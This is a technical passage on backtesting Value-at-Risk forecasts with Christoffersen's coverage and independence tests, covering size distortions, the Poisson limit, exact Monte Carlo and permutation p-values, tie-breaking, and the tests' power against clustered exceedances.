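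The second row shows the bank with three exceedances, two of them adjacent. The chi-squared p-value of its LR_cc was 0.063, but only 2.4% of one-year records from a correct model contain any adjacent exceedances. This is a first sign that the p-value is too high.

With more exceedances the error changes direction, and the test can reject a correct forecaster for having too little clustering. A thousand correct 5% forecasts produce about 50 exceedances and 2.5 adjacent pairs on average, but 9.2% of such records have no adjacent pair. With 50 isolated exceedances, LR_ind is about 5.3, which is enough to reject independence at the 5% level and, on its own, to push LR_cc past its 10% critical value of 4.61.

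With 45 isolated exceedances instead of the expected 50, LR_ind falls to 4.25 but LR_uc rises from zero to 0.54, so LR_cc is 4.79. A record of 1,000 forecasts with no adjacent exceedances has an LR_cc of at least about 4.7, however many exceedances it contains, so it always fails the joint test at the 10% level.

The test starts to reject records without consecutive exceedances quite suddenly as the record gets longer. With 750 forecasts and 37 isolated exceedances, LR_cc is only about 3.9, so a typical record of this kind passes. From roughly 960 forecasts onward, all such records fail. At that length they make up about 10% of correct records, so they alone produce as many false rejections as the test is meant to allow. The problem eases at greater lengths because these records become rarer, falling to about 5% of correct records at 1,250 forecasts.

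### Simulated sizes

Berkowitz and colleagues measured these errors by simulation. For each record length they drew 10,000 sequences of independent exceedance indicators with the correct rate, applied each test with its chi-squared critical value at the nominal 10% level, and counted the rejections. A test with the right size would show 10% throughout. Their Kupiec test is LR_uc, and their Markov test is LR_cc:

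| Forecasts | LR_uc, p = 0.01 | LR_cc, p = 0.01 | LR_uc, p = 0.05 | LR_cc, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.2% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| 500 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| 750 | 10.0% | 6.6% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| 1,000 | 11.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| 1,250 | 11.6% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 1,500 | 12.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 15.2% |

The 12.2% for LR_uc in the first row matches the exact calculation. At 500 forecasts, the exact figure is 7.1%, between their 6.8% and Lopez's 7.5%.

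The joint test, LR_cc, rejects too rarely with 1% forecasts and too often with 5% forecasts at every length in the table. Neither error shrinks steadily as the number of forecasts grows. For 5% forecasts, the size is further from 10% after 1,500 forecasts than after 250. It peaks at 20.9% after 1,000 forecasts, just past the length at which the test begins to reject every record without pairs. Those records account for 9.2 percentage points of the peak.

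The 5.0% figure for a year of 1% forecasts excludes the 8.1% of samples with no exceedances, in which LR_cc would be high enough to reject. The evidence that the joint test can reject too rarely is stronger at 500 forecasts, where fewer than 1% of samples have no exceedances. At that sample size, Lopez found that LR_cc rejected only 1.8% of correct records at the nominal 5% level, but 7.0% at the nominal 10% level. Much of the difference comes from records with a single exceedance, which make up 3.3% of all correct records and have an LR_cc of about 4.82, between the critical values of 4.61 (10% level) and 5.99 (5% level).

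The two simulations give different results for 5% forecasts. With 500 forecasts, LR_cc rejects at the nominal 10% level 9.9% of the time in Lopez and 12.8% in Berkowitz and colleagues. Each used 10,000 samples, so the gap is too wide to be chance, and some detail of the calculation probably differs. The 20.9% may therefore be somewhat high. The test still clearly rejects too often at 1,000 forecasts, since records without pairs alone account for nearly all the rejections a 10% level allows.

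Berkowitz and colleagues concluded that for 1% VaR and small samples, the chi-squared critical values "can be highly misleading", and they did not use them when comparing the tests' power. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports sizes of 4% to 5% at the nominal 5% level for 572 forecasts, but this is weak evidence about the sizes for 250 forecasts.

### Only a few p-values are possible

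These jumps occur because the statistics can take only a few values. Kaszyński, Kamiński and Pankratz (2020), in *Assessment of the size of VaR backtests for small samples*, studied the whole distribution of p-values, since the rejection rate at one significance level may depend on which side of a jump that level falls. They simulated 10,000 correct records of 250, 500 and 1,000 forecasts and plotted the share each test rejected against every significance level from 0 to 1. A test with the right size at every level would give a straight diagonal line, but their plots looked like staircases.

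They also counted the distinct p-values that each test produced between 0.01 and 0.1, the range in which most decisions are made:

| Forecasts | p | LR_uc | LR_ind | LR_cc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.01 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 6 | 20 | 29 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 7 | 49 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 13 | 162 | 208 |

The three p-values for LR_uc in the first row, 0.019, 0.025 and 0.059, correspond to seven, zero and six exceedances. LR_cc can take more values because it also depends on the number of adjacent pairs. A test that uses the waiting times between exceedances produced 834 distinct p-values for a year of 1% forecasts, because waiting times can vary much more than a count with an expected value of 2.5.

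Kaszyński and colleagues also averaged the gap between the actual and nominal rejection rates over all significance levels. For a year of 1% forecasts, this average was 0.08 for LR_uc, 0.10 for LR_cc and 0.29 for LR_ind. The gap for LR_ind is so large because the statistic is nearly always close to zero, so its p-values cluster near 1. This makes little difference to an examiner who only checks whether a p-value is below 0.05, but it matters to one who reads a p-value of 0.8 as evidence of independence. In a one-year record, a p-value of 0.8 usually means only that there were about three exceedances and no two were adjacent.

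Their results for LR_cc with 5% forecasts deserve less weight. They show over-rejection at virtually every significance level, averaging 8 percentage points over levels up to 10% with 500 forecasts. Lopez found almost none in the same setting, and Berkowitz and colleagues found much less. The counts of distinct p-values are more reliable, and those for LR_uc can be checked by hand.

Discreteness also limits what any correction can achieve. Suppose an examiner with a year of 1% forecasts looks for a better critical value than the chi-squared one. LR_uc is largest for records with eight or more exceedances, followed by those with seven, then zero, then six. Rejecting only the first group gives a size of 0.4%. Adding records with seven exceedances raises it to 1.4%, adding those with zero raises it to 9.5%, and adding those with six raises it to 12.2%. No critical value gives a size of 5%, or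 any other size between 1.4% and 9.5%. Kaszyński and colleagues recommend simulated p-values instead of the chi-squared formula, but note that simulation does not remove the discreteness.

### The Poisson limit

The chi-squared theorem keeps p fixed while the number of forecasts grows, so even adjacent pairs of exceedances eventually become plentiful. Hoga (2018), in *Extending the Limits of Backtesting via the ‘Vanishing p’-Approach*, proves a theorem in which p shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, so exceedances stay rare in the limit, as they are in practice. The theorem covers a Ljung–Box-type statistic, a relative of the independence test. This statistic sums the squared correlations between the exceedance indicator and its values 1, 2, …, d dates earlier. The correlations use the promised rate p instead of the observed share of exceedances, so the statistic also responds to a wrong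 exceedance rate.

The null hypothesis is the same as Christoffersen's. As T grows and p shrinks, the result depends on what happens to Tp²:

- If Tp² grows without limit, the statistic approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For this, p must shrink more slowly than 1/√T.
- If Tp² approaches a positive number λ, the statistic approaches (1/λ) Σ (Z_j − λ)², where Z_1, …, Z_d are independent Poisson variables with mean λ.

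A Poisson distribution describes the number of times a rare event occurs in many nearly independent trials. A pair of exceedances on adjacent dates has probability p² at each of about T steps, so the number of such pairs is approximately Poisson with mean Tp². The same holds for pairs two dates apart. When Tp² is large, each count is nearly normal and the sum of squares is again nearly chi-squared.

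With only adjacent dates (d = 1) and a year of 1% forecasts, λ is 0.025. The limiting statistic is then 0.025 with probability 97.5% and 38 with probability 2.4%, with almost no chance of any other value, whereas the chi-squared distribution is continuous. The statistic takes the lower value if the record contains no adjacent pair and the higher value if it contains one.

Berkowitz and colleagues' simulations show this pattern in a similar test, which compares only successive dates but uses the observed exceedance share. With 1% forecasts and a nominal level of 10%, the test rejected 2.5% of records of correct forecasts at 250 forecasts, 4.4% at 500 and 6.7% at 750. These rates are close to the chances that such a record contains exceedances on two successive dates at least once (2.4%, 4.8% and 7.2%), so at these lengths the test does little more than check for a single such pair.

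Hoga's theorem does not cover Christoffersen's likelihood ratio, and its limit can't be used directly as the distribution of LR_ind. Both statistics depend on the Poisson number of adjacent pairs, but they are different functions of it. With 1,000 forecasts at the 5% level and no adjacent pair, the squared form gives about 2.5, just under the 10% critical value of 2.71, while LR_ind is about 5.3 if there are 50 exceedances. The theorem explains why the chi-squared approximation breaks down when adjacent pairs are scarce, but it doesn't predict how often LR_cc will reject.

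The condition on Tp² also means that a good approximation can require a long record. Hoga compared the Poisson and chi-squared limits at λ = 0.5 and λ = 2.5, with d = 5. The two were closer at λ = 2.5 but still differed noticeably in the upper tail, where the critical values lie. Daily 5% forecasts reach λ = 2.5 after 1,000 trading days (about four years), while daily 1% forecasts take 25,000 (about a century).

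Hoga then checked the Poisson limit in simulations with 250, 500 and 1,000 forecasts, a million samples each, and values of Tp² from 0.1 to 2.9. The test's size was poor for almost all of the exceedance rates tried when it used chi-squared critical values. It was close to the intended level with critical values from the Poisson limit, even for 250 forecasts. Because the statistic and its limit are both discrete, Hoga added a tiny random number to each so that the test could hit any chosen significance level.

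Those results assume that the forecaster knows the true model. In a second set of simulations, the forecaster estimated a volatility model from the preceding 1,000 days, and every version of the test rejected more often. Estimation errors make the intervals slightly wrong, so the indicators no longer satisfy the null hypothesis exactly. The problem grew as the evaluation period became longer relative to the estimation period. Even critical values simulated from the exact null distribution no longer gave the right size, because that distribution doesn't account for estimation error. For the smallest exceedance rates, however, using the chi-squared distribution caused a larger error than estimating the model did.

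## How a Monte Carlo p-value is computed and why it is exact

The null hypothesis of the conditional coverage test specifies the whole exceedance record. For the bank, it is 250 independent draws, each with a 1% chance of being an exceedance. A computer can generate thousands of such records in a moment, so the examiner doesn't need the chi-squared approximation. The bank's statistic can be compared directly with those that correct forecasts produce in records of the same length:

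1. Compute the statistic from the observed record and call it LR_0. For the bank's LR_cc, this is 5.524.
2. Simulate N records of the same length, making each date an exceedance with probability p, independently of the other dates.
3. Compute the statistic from each simulated record, using the same formula and the same rules for empty cells. Call the results LR_1, …, LR_N.
4. Rank the statistics, and let B be the number of simulated ones that are at least as large as LR_0.
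5. Report the Monte Carlo p-value, p̂ = (B + 1)/(N + 1), and reject the null hypothesis if it is at most the chosen significance level α.

With N = 9,999, about 241 simulated values of LR_cc will be at least as large as the bank's. The p-value is then 242/10,000, or about 0.024, compared with 0.063 from the chi-squared distribution.

### Why the formula adds 1

The obvious estimate of the p-value is B/N, the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this estimate is unbiased but makes the test reject too often. Let u be the true probability that a simulated statistic is at least as large as the observed one. Given u, B has a binomial distribution. If the statistic is continuous and the null hypothesis is true, u itself is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over u gives

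P(B = b) = ∫₀¹ C(N, b) u^b (1 − u)^(N−b) du = 1/(N + 1) for b = 0, 1, …, N.

All N + 1 values of B are therefore equally likely. An examiner who runs 100 simulations and rejects when B/N ≤ 0.05 will reject for six of the 101 possible values (0 to 5), which gives a size of 5.9%. With 20 simulations, the size is 2/21, or 9.5%.

B/N can also be exactly zero, even when the examiner runs few simulations. Phipson and Smyth consider a genetics study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 simulations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. A supervisor screening many trading desks would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

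Adding 1 to both counts treats the observed record as one of the draws from the null distribution, which it is if the null hypothesis is true.

### Why the level holds for any number of simulations

*Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters* (Dufour, 2006) gives the general proof. Under the null hypothesis, the observed record and the N simulated ones are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and the examiner applies the same formula to each. The statistics LR_0, LR_1, …, LR_N are therefore exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If we assume for now that no two can be equal, LR_0 is equally likely to have any rank from largest to smallest.

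If LR_0 is the j-th largest, j − 1 simulated statistics exceed it and p̂ = j/(N + 1). The test rejects when j is at most α(N + 1), so

P(p̂ ≤ α) = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ / (N + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. This equals α whenever α(N + 1) is a whole number, and is slightly smaller otherwise. At the 5% level, 19 simulations are enough. The test then rejects only if the observed statistic is the largest of the 20, which has a probability of 1/20 under the null hypothesis.

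The argument holds even when the record is short, exceedances are few or N is small. It also holds for a badly chosen statistic, which will have low power but still give a valid p-value. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that any systematic bias in the formula affects the observed and simulated statistics alike.

A test has level α if its size is at most α. Dufour and Khalaf (2001), in *Monte Carlo Test Methods in Econometrics*, call a test exact if its level holds at the given sample size, rather than only in the limit. They contrast this with the bootstrap, which also simulates data, but usually from a model fitted to the observed data, so its level is guaranteed only in large samples.

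With a small N, two examiners with the same record can also reach different conclusions. Marriott (1979), in *Barnard's Monte Carlo Tests*, calls this a "blurred" critical region, in which a given value of the statistic is significant only with some probability. Each simulated value has a 2.41% chance of being at least as large as the bank's LR_cc. With N = 19, the examiner rejects at the 5% level only if none of the simulated values is that large, and the probability of this is 0.9759^19, or 63%. With N = 99, up to four can be that large, and the probability of rejection is 91%. With N = 999, it is practically 100%, but the reported p-value can still fall anywhere from about 0.015 to 0.034. With N = 9,999, that range narrows to between 0.021 and 0.027.

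More simulations also increase power, though Dufour describes the gain from very long simulations as typically rather small. Exceedance records take little computing time to simulate, and the better reason to use a large N for them is that other people can reproduce the result.

### From random permutations to bank risk

The idea is much older than its use in finance. In the 1930s Ronald Fisher proposed testing whether two groups differ by reassigning the group labels in every possible way, which was impractical for all but small samples. In 1957 Dwass suggested using only a random sample of the permutations, and calculated bounds on the resulting loss of power. In 1963 George Barnard extended the idea to data simulated from a null hypothesis, in a published comment on a paper about point processes. According to Phipson and Smyth, Fisher, Dwass and Barnard all gave an exact p-value, but later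 writers largely forgot the results for random permutations. Many textbooks came to recommend estimates such as B/N instead.

Dufour extended the method to statistics that can tie and to null hypotheses with unknown parameters. The paper circulated for years before its publication in 2006, and Christoffersen and Pelletier used the method in 2003 to test VaR forecasts. They chose N = 9,999, as did Berkowitz and colleagues, so N + 1 is 10,000 and α(N + 1) is a whole number at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels. *Exact inference in diagnosing Value-at-Risk estimates* applies the method to two other tests, including Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test, which checks whether past information helps predict exceedances.

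Małecka (2021), in *Testing for a serial correlation*, writes that simulation gives the correct level but "impedes practical implementation". This objection concerns a test based on the waiting times between exceedances, which requires numerical optimization for every simulated record. It matters little for Christoffersen's test, which needs only four counts and a few logarithms.

### The bank's p-value without simulation

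Christoffersen's test does not require simulation. Under the null hypothesis, every record of T forecasts with k exceedances has probability p^k (1 − p)^(T−k), so one can find the statistic's distribution by counting the records that give each value.

Suppose the k exceedances form r separate runs, where an isolated exceedance is a run of length one. There are C(k−1, r−1) ways to divide k exceedances into r runs. The T − k quiet dates leave T − k + 1 places for a run, including the two ends of the record, and each place can hold at most one. The number of such records is therefore

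C(k−1, r−1) · C(T−k+1, r).

A run of m exceedances contains m − 1 adjacent pairs, so k exceedances in r runs give T_11 = k − r. The other three counts also depend on whether the record starts or ends with an exceedance, so the examiner must treat those cases separately. For T = 250 there are 2^250 possible records but only 15,751 possible combinations of k and r, including the one for the record with no exceedances.

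The bank's record has k = 3 and r = 2. There are C(2, 1) · C(248, 2) = 61,256 records of this kind, each with probability 0.01³ × 0.99^247, so their total probability is 0.51%. Adding up all the records whose LR_cc is at least 5.524 gives the exact p-value. The values of LR_cc below are for records that neither start nor end with an exceedance:

| Kind of record | LR_cc | Contribution to the p-value |
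|---|---|---|
| Two exceedances, adjacent | 7.60 | 0.21% |
| Three exceedances, exactly two adjacent | 5.52 | 0.51% |
| Six exceedances, one adjacent pair | 6.01 | 0.30% |
| Seven or more exceedances, in any order | 5.53 or more | 1.35% |
| All other records | varies | 0.05% |
| **Total** | | **2.4%** |

The exact p-value is 0.024, so a joint test at the 5% level rejects the bank's forecasts, which the chi-squared version passed.

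More than half of this p-value comes from records with at least seven exceedances, most of which have no adjacent pair. LR_cc measures departures from the null hypothesis in either direction, so a bank with far too many exceedances counts as at least as extreme as one with three exceedances and an adjacent pair. Records with one adjacent pair count towards the p-value if they have two, three or six exceedances, but most of those with four or five do not. Their LR_cc is lower, at 4.89 or 5.13, because a pair is less surprising among four or five exceedances than among three, and the number of exceedances is not high enough to offset this.

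A year with no exceedances has an LR_cc of 5.005, slightly below the bank's statistic, so it doesn't count toward the bank's p-value. Such years make up 8.1% of records when the forecasts are correct. If the bank's statistic had been 5.005, they would have counted, and the exact p-value would have been much larger, at 0.111.

### Ties

Many records share the same value of LR_cc, which violates the assumption that no two statistics are equal. The procedure above counts every tie as if the simulated statistic were larger. Dufour proves that this keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below the chosen level, but it can make the test conservative, so that true null hypotheses are rejected less often than intended.

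For a year of 1% forecasts, no exact p-value for LR_cc lies between 0.029 and 0.111. A test that counts all ties toward the p-value therefore rejects only 2.9% of records from correct forecasts at both the 5% and 10% levels.

To get the intended size, Dufour breaks ties at random, a method that Jaroslav Hájek had used for tests based on ranks. The examiner draws N + 1 independent numbers U_0, U_1, …, U_N, uniform between 0 and 1, and attaches one to each statistic. A simulated statistic that equals LR_0 counts as larger only if its U_i is at least U_0. The p-value becomes

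p̃ = (N·G̃ + 1)/(N + 1), where

G̃ = (1/N) Σ 1(LR_i > LR_0) + (1/N) Σ 1(LR_i = LR_0) · 1(U_i ≥ U_0),

and 1(·) is 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise. The pairs (LR_i, U_i) are still exchangeable and almost surely never tie, so the earlier proof applies to them. The size is again ⌊α(N + 1)⌋/(N + 1).

Christoffersen and Pelletier's working paper gives a slightly different formula. It starts with 1 minus the share of simulated statistics strictly below LR_0, which already includes all the ties, and then adds some of the ties again. Dufour instead subtracts the share less than or equal to LR_0. For the bank, the working paper's formula would give a p-value between 0.024 and 0.029, rather than the correct 0.019 to 0.024. The error makes p-values too large, so a test using this formula would still be valid but have less power.

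The bank's range is narrow because records that tie with the bank's have a total probability of only 0.5%. At the 5% level, the examiner rejects however the ties are broken. For a year with no exceedances, the randomized p-value ranges from 0.029 to 0.111, depending on U_0. The examiner would reject about a quarter of such years at the 5% level and pass the rest, although their records are identical.

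Random tie-breaking may also have affected published p-values. One of the trading desks that Berkowitz and colleagues studied had a single exceedance in 623 days, against about six expected. One exceedance provides almost no evidence about independence, so LR_uc and LR_cc are nearly equal, at 6.846 and 6.849, but their reported Monte Carlo p-values are 0.009 and 0.018. A correct 1% VaR produces exactly one exceedance in 623 days about 1.2% of the time, so random tie-breaking alone could account for this gap.

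Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, note that a randomized test has exactly the nominal level but is less reproducible, and say that the choice depends on the context. Random tie-breaking makes sense in a study of power, where the researcher averages over thousands of records and wants every test to have the same size. When a bank faces a penalty, its result shouldn't depend on a random number. For a single record, the examiner should report the conservative p-value and could add the lower end of the range.

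In either case, the software must detect ties. Two records with the same LR_cc can have computed values that differ in the last decimal place if the computer adds the terms in a different order. Rounding the statistics to, say, ten decimals before comparing them avoids this.

### When the exceedance rate is unknown

Step 2 of the procedure requires a value for p. For LR_uc and LR_cc, the null hypothesis sets p to the value the forecaster promised. The null hypothesis therefore has no nuisance parameter, meaning no unknown quantity that affects the distribution of the statistic but is not what the examiner wants to test.

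The null hypothesis of independence alone, π_01 = π_11, has a nuisance parameter because it allows any common value, and the distribution of LR_ind depends on that value. Simulating at the promised rate therefore tests both the rate and independence, even if the statistic is LR_ind.

Suppose an examiner simulates LR_ind for a year of correct 1% VaR forecasts. Seven exceedances with no two adjacent give an LR_ind of only about 0.4, but just 3.5% of the simulated records reach that value, because a correct 1% VaR so rarely has seven exceedances. The examiner would therefore reject independence at the 5% level. A bank whose exceedances are independent but occur at a rate of 5% would have at least seven exceedances, none of them adjacent, in about 52% of years. The examiner would reject independence in all of those years, even though only the bank's exceedance rate is wrong.

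The remedy is to keep the observed exceedances and shuffle their dates. If the exceedances are independent with a constant rate, every arrangement of k exceedances over T dates is equally likely, whatever the rate. The bank's three exceedances in the running example can fall on 250 dates in C(250, 3) = 2,573,000 ways. At least two exceedances are adjacent in 61,504 of these arrangements, and each of those gives an LR_ind of at least the bank's 5.425. The other arrangements all give much smaller values. The permutation p-value is therefore 61,504/2,573,000, or about 0.024.

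It is a coincidence that this matches the p-value of LR_cc, most of which came from records with a different number of exceedances. The exact results for the bank are:

| Statistic | Bank's value | Chi-squared p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR_uc | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| LR_ind | 5.43 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| LR_cc | 5.52 | 0.063 | 0.024 |

The exact p-value for LR_uc is 1 because no other number of exceedances fits the 1% rate better than three in 249. With exact p-values, the examiner rejects both independence and conditional coverage at the 5% level, which resolves the conflict between the two chi-squared results.

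With more exceedances, there are too many arrangements to list, so the examiner can draw random ones and use (B + 1)/(N + 1) as before. Hemerik and Goeman stress that this differs from a Monte Carlo test. Simulated records are independent draws from the null distribution, whereas shuffled records all have the same number of exceedances as the observed one. For the proof to apply here, the observed record must count as one of the arrangements, and the permitted reorderings must form a group, meaning that applying one after another, or undoing one, always gives another in the set. The set of all reorderings forms a group, but a hand-picked subset may not, and the test can then reject too often.

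Permutation tests are often conservative when the data are discrete. With three exceedances, a test at the 5% level rejects independence only if two of them are adjacent, so its size is 2.4%.

Dufour's maximized Monte Carlo test is a more general remedy for nuisance parameters. The examiner computes a Monte Carlo p-value for every value of the unknown parameter that the null hypothesis allows, and reports the largest. If the null hypothesis is true, those values include the parameter's true value, so the largest p-value can't be smaller than the valid p-value computed there. The test therefore rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than its nominal level, and possibly less often.

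To test independence in this way, the examiner would draw one set of uniform random numbers for each simulated record and keep them fixed. At a trial rate π, a date is an exceedance if its random number is below π. The p-value moves in jumps as π changes, so Dufour recommends search methods that don't need derivatives. With only one unknown rate, trying a fine grid of values would be enough. A faster version uses only the estimated rate, here 3/250. This is a form of bootstrap and loses the guarantee in small samples, but if the p-value at the estimated rate is above α, the maximum must be too, and the examiner can skip the search.

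For testing independence, shuffling is simpler and avoids the search. The maximized test is more useful when the null hypothesis allows a range of rates, for example when a bank claims only that its exceedance rate is at most 1%. The R package *julienneves/MaxMC* (2024) has one function for Dufour's Monte Carlo test with tie-breaking and another for his maximized version.

### Records for which the statistic is undefined

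Software may return a missing value for LR_ind and LR_cc when a simulated record has no exceedances, because π_11 then has no estimate. Berkowitz and colleagues report how often they could compute each test in their simulations of correct forecasts. The table gives their results for LR_cc and for two tests based on the waiting times between exceedances, known as the geometric and Weibull tests:

| Forecasts | p | LR_cc | Geometric test | Weibull test |
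|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.01 | 91.9% | 71.2% | 69.0% |
| 500 | 0.01 | 99.4% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| 750 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The waiting-time tests are more often impossible to compute because they need more than one exceedance. Berkowitz and colleagues could compute neither test for the desk with a single exceedance in 623 days. They also simulated faulty VaR forecasts for each of four desks, and over 250 days at the 1% level they could compute LR_cc for 86% to 94% of the simulated records.

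For an empty record, one without an exceedance, an examiner can set LR_ind to zero, as in the exact p-values above, or discard the simulated record and draw a replacement. In their study of power, Christoffersen and Pelletier discarded records with fewer than two exceedances, arguing that a risk manager would probably not start testing before a couple had occurred.

Each rule gives a valid p-value, but discarding records makes it conditional on having enough exceedances to run the test. For the bank, the p-value of LR_cc is 0.024 if the simulation keeps every record, 0.026 if it drops those with no exceedances, and 0.034 if it drops those with fewer than two. The test rejects the bank's forecasts at the 5% level under all three rules.

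The proof of exactness requires the observed record to follow the same rule as the simulated ones. Suppose an examiner drops the empty records from the simulation but still computes an LR_cc of 5.005 for a bank with no exceedances. Only about 3% of the remaining simulated records have a statistic that large, so the bank fails at the 5% level. With the empty records included, its p-value would have been 0.111. Because of this mismatch, the test would reject more than 11% of correct forecasters at a nominal level of 5%.

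Software can cause a similar mismatch without the examiner noticing. If the code returns a missing value for an empty record's LR_cc, comparing it with the observed statistic gives "false" in many programming languages, so the record stays in N but never adds to B. The p-value for the bank in the running example would still be right, because the correct LR_cc for an empty record is 5.005, which is below the bank's 5.524. For an observed statistic of 5.005 or less, the p-value would be too small by about 0.08.

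## How well the test detects clustered exceedances

Monte Carlo p-values control how often the test rejects good forecasts, but its power to reject bad ones depends mainly on how many exceedances the record contains and how they cluster. The test detects clustering best when an exceedance makes another more likely on the next date, and much less well when exceedances bunch together over days or weeks without being adjacent.

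### Clustering from one date to the next

The test's own alternative hypothesis is a first-order Markov chain, so this is its most favorable case. Let ρ = π_11 − π_01, the amount by which an exceedance raises the chance of another on the next date. If the long-run exceedance rate is p, then

π_01 = p(1 − ρ) and π_11 = p + ρ(1 − p).

With 5% forecasts and ρ = 0.2, for example, the chance of an exceedance is 24% after an exceedance and 4% otherwise. ρ is also the correlation between successive indicators.

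*Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* reports how often the tests rejected at the 5% level in simulations of such chains, with 572 forecasts per record and 5,000 records for each combination of p and ρ:

| ρ | LR_ind, p = 0.01 | LR_cc, p = 0.01 | LR_ind, p = 0.05 | LR_cc, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 0.05 | 15.9% | 11.4% | 18.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.10 | 28.5% | 22.1% | 46.2% | 39.0% |
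| 0.20 | 51.3% | 42.6% | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.30 | 67.6% | 62.8% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 0.50 | 75.9% | 81.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

At ρ = 0.2, the joint test detects the clustering 83.9% of the time with 5% forecasts but only 42.6% of the time with 1% forecasts. With 1% forecasts, the detection rate reaches 81.5% only at ρ = 0.5, when half of exceedances are immediately followed by another.

The gap comes from the precision of π̂_11, which is estimated only from the dates after an exceedance. There are about 29 such dates with 5% forecasts and about six with 1% forecasts. At ρ = 0.2, the standard error of π̂_11 is roughly 0.08 with 5% forecasts and 0.17 with 1% forecasts, so the same difference of 0.2 is 2.5 standard errors at 5% and 1.2 at 1%.

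With so few exceedances, counting adjacent pairs is more informative. For 1% forecasts with ρ = 0.2, about 39% of records contain no adjacent pair, and LR_ind almost never rejects without one. A single pair is enough for rejection only if the record has at most six exceedances in total. At ρ = 0.5, about 76% of records contain a pair, almost exactly the share that LR_ind rejects. Another 6% have no exceedances. LR_cc rejects these because the count is too low, which is why it rejects more often than LR_ind in the last row.

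A shorter record makes clustering even harder to detect. With ρ = 0.2, only about 34% of one-year records of 1% forecasts would contain consecutive exceedances, so the independence test's power could hardly be higher than that.

The first row of the table gives the tests' size. For 1% forecasts, the size is below the 4% to 5% given in the paper's text. The simulation used chi-squared critical values. Monte Carlo p-values with random tie-breaking would raise the size to 5% and increase the power somewhat.

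Clustering also affects the coverage test. At ρ = 0.5, LR_uc rejected 21.4% of records with 1% forecasts and 24.3% with 5% forecasts, although the long-run rate was correct. In long records, first-order clustering multiplies the variance of the exceedance count by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 3 at ρ = 0.5.

### When exceedances fall days apart

Market turbulence usually lasts for weeks or months, and it raises the chance of an exceedance on each of those days. Suppose a forecaster's intervals don't adapt, so the chance of an exceedance is 2% in calm periods and 20% in turbulent ones. If turbulent periods make up a sixth of all days, the average is 5%, which is the intended rate. After an exceedance, the probability that the period is turbulent is two-thirds, so the chance of another exceedance the next day is 14%. If turbulent periods last for months, the chance is almost as high a week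 later.

A first-order Markov chain with the same 14% would have a ρ of about 0.095, and the chance of an exceedance would already have fallen to 5.9% two days after the last one. LR_ind uses only the first day after each exceedance, so in the turbulent case it leaves out most of the evidence. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014) argue similarly in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests* that exceedances can cluster simply because their probability changes over time, and that tests based on first-order correlation often fail to detect this.

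Christoffersen and Pelletier measured the loss of power using returns simulated from a GARCH model, in which each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and return. They chose parameters that made the returns resemble those of a stock portfolio. Volatility averaged 20% a year and rose more after losses than after gains, and half of a shock's effect on it faded in about 27 trading days. They computed VaR by historical simulation, which reacts slowly to changes in volatility, and tested the exceedances for independence using Monte Carlo p-values.

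They compared LR_ind with a test based on durations, the numbers of days between successive exceedances. This test fits a Weibull distribution, which allows the chance of an exceedance to fall as time passes since the last one. These are the rejection rates at the 1% significance level over 1,000 replications, with a 250-day window for historical simulation:

| Forecasts | LR_ind, p = 0.01 | Weibull, p = 0.01 | LR_ind, p = 0.05 | Weibull, p = 0.05 |
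|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| 750 | 9.4% | 8.9% | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| 1,000 | 11.1% | 16.9% | 30.6% | 56.7% |
| 1,250 | 13.9% | 22.4% | 29.8% | 65.2% |
| 1,500 | 18.8% | 33.5% | 37.0% | 73.0% |

With 1,250 forecasts at 5%, the Weibull test rejected 65.2% of the time and LR_ind 29.8%. With a 500-day window, the rejection rates were 67.6% and 39.7%. For 1% forecasts, both tests always rejected more often with the longer window. Christoffersen and Pelletier concluded that banks may gain little from collecting longer price histories for historical simulation, because a shorter window adapts faster when volatility is persistent.

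These figures somewhat overstate the test's power because they exclude records with fewer than two exceedances, which can't show clustering. The exclusion has the most effect on short records of 1% forecasts. With a 500-day window and a 5% significance level, LR_ind rejected 33.2% of records with 500 such forecasts but only 29.4% of those with 750. It also rejected fewer records of 5% forecasts (30.1% with 500), although these contain far more exceedances. Christoffersen and Pelletier attribute both unexpected results to the exclusion. Chance may also have contributed, since with 1,000 replications the drop from 33.2% to 29.4% is less than two standard errors.

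### Comparing the tests on trading-desk returns

Berkowitz and colleagues ran a larger comparison based on four trading desks at an international bank. They fitted a GARCH model to each desk's daily profits and losses, simulated 10,000 records from each model, and computed VaR by historical simulation with a 250-day window. All tests used Monte Carlo p-values and a 10% significance level. For desk 1 and 1% forecasts, the rejection rates were:

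| Forecasts | LR_uc | LR_cc | Ljung–Box, 1 lag | Ljung–Box, 5 lags | Geometric | CAViaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 42.0% |
| 500 | 6.1% | 19.1% | 22.9% | 42.0% | 26.4% | 42.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 16.8% | 37.1% | 51.9% | 34.2% | 61.8% |
| 1,500 | 2.3% | 20.2% | 44.6% | 60.3% | 41.0% | 73.7% |

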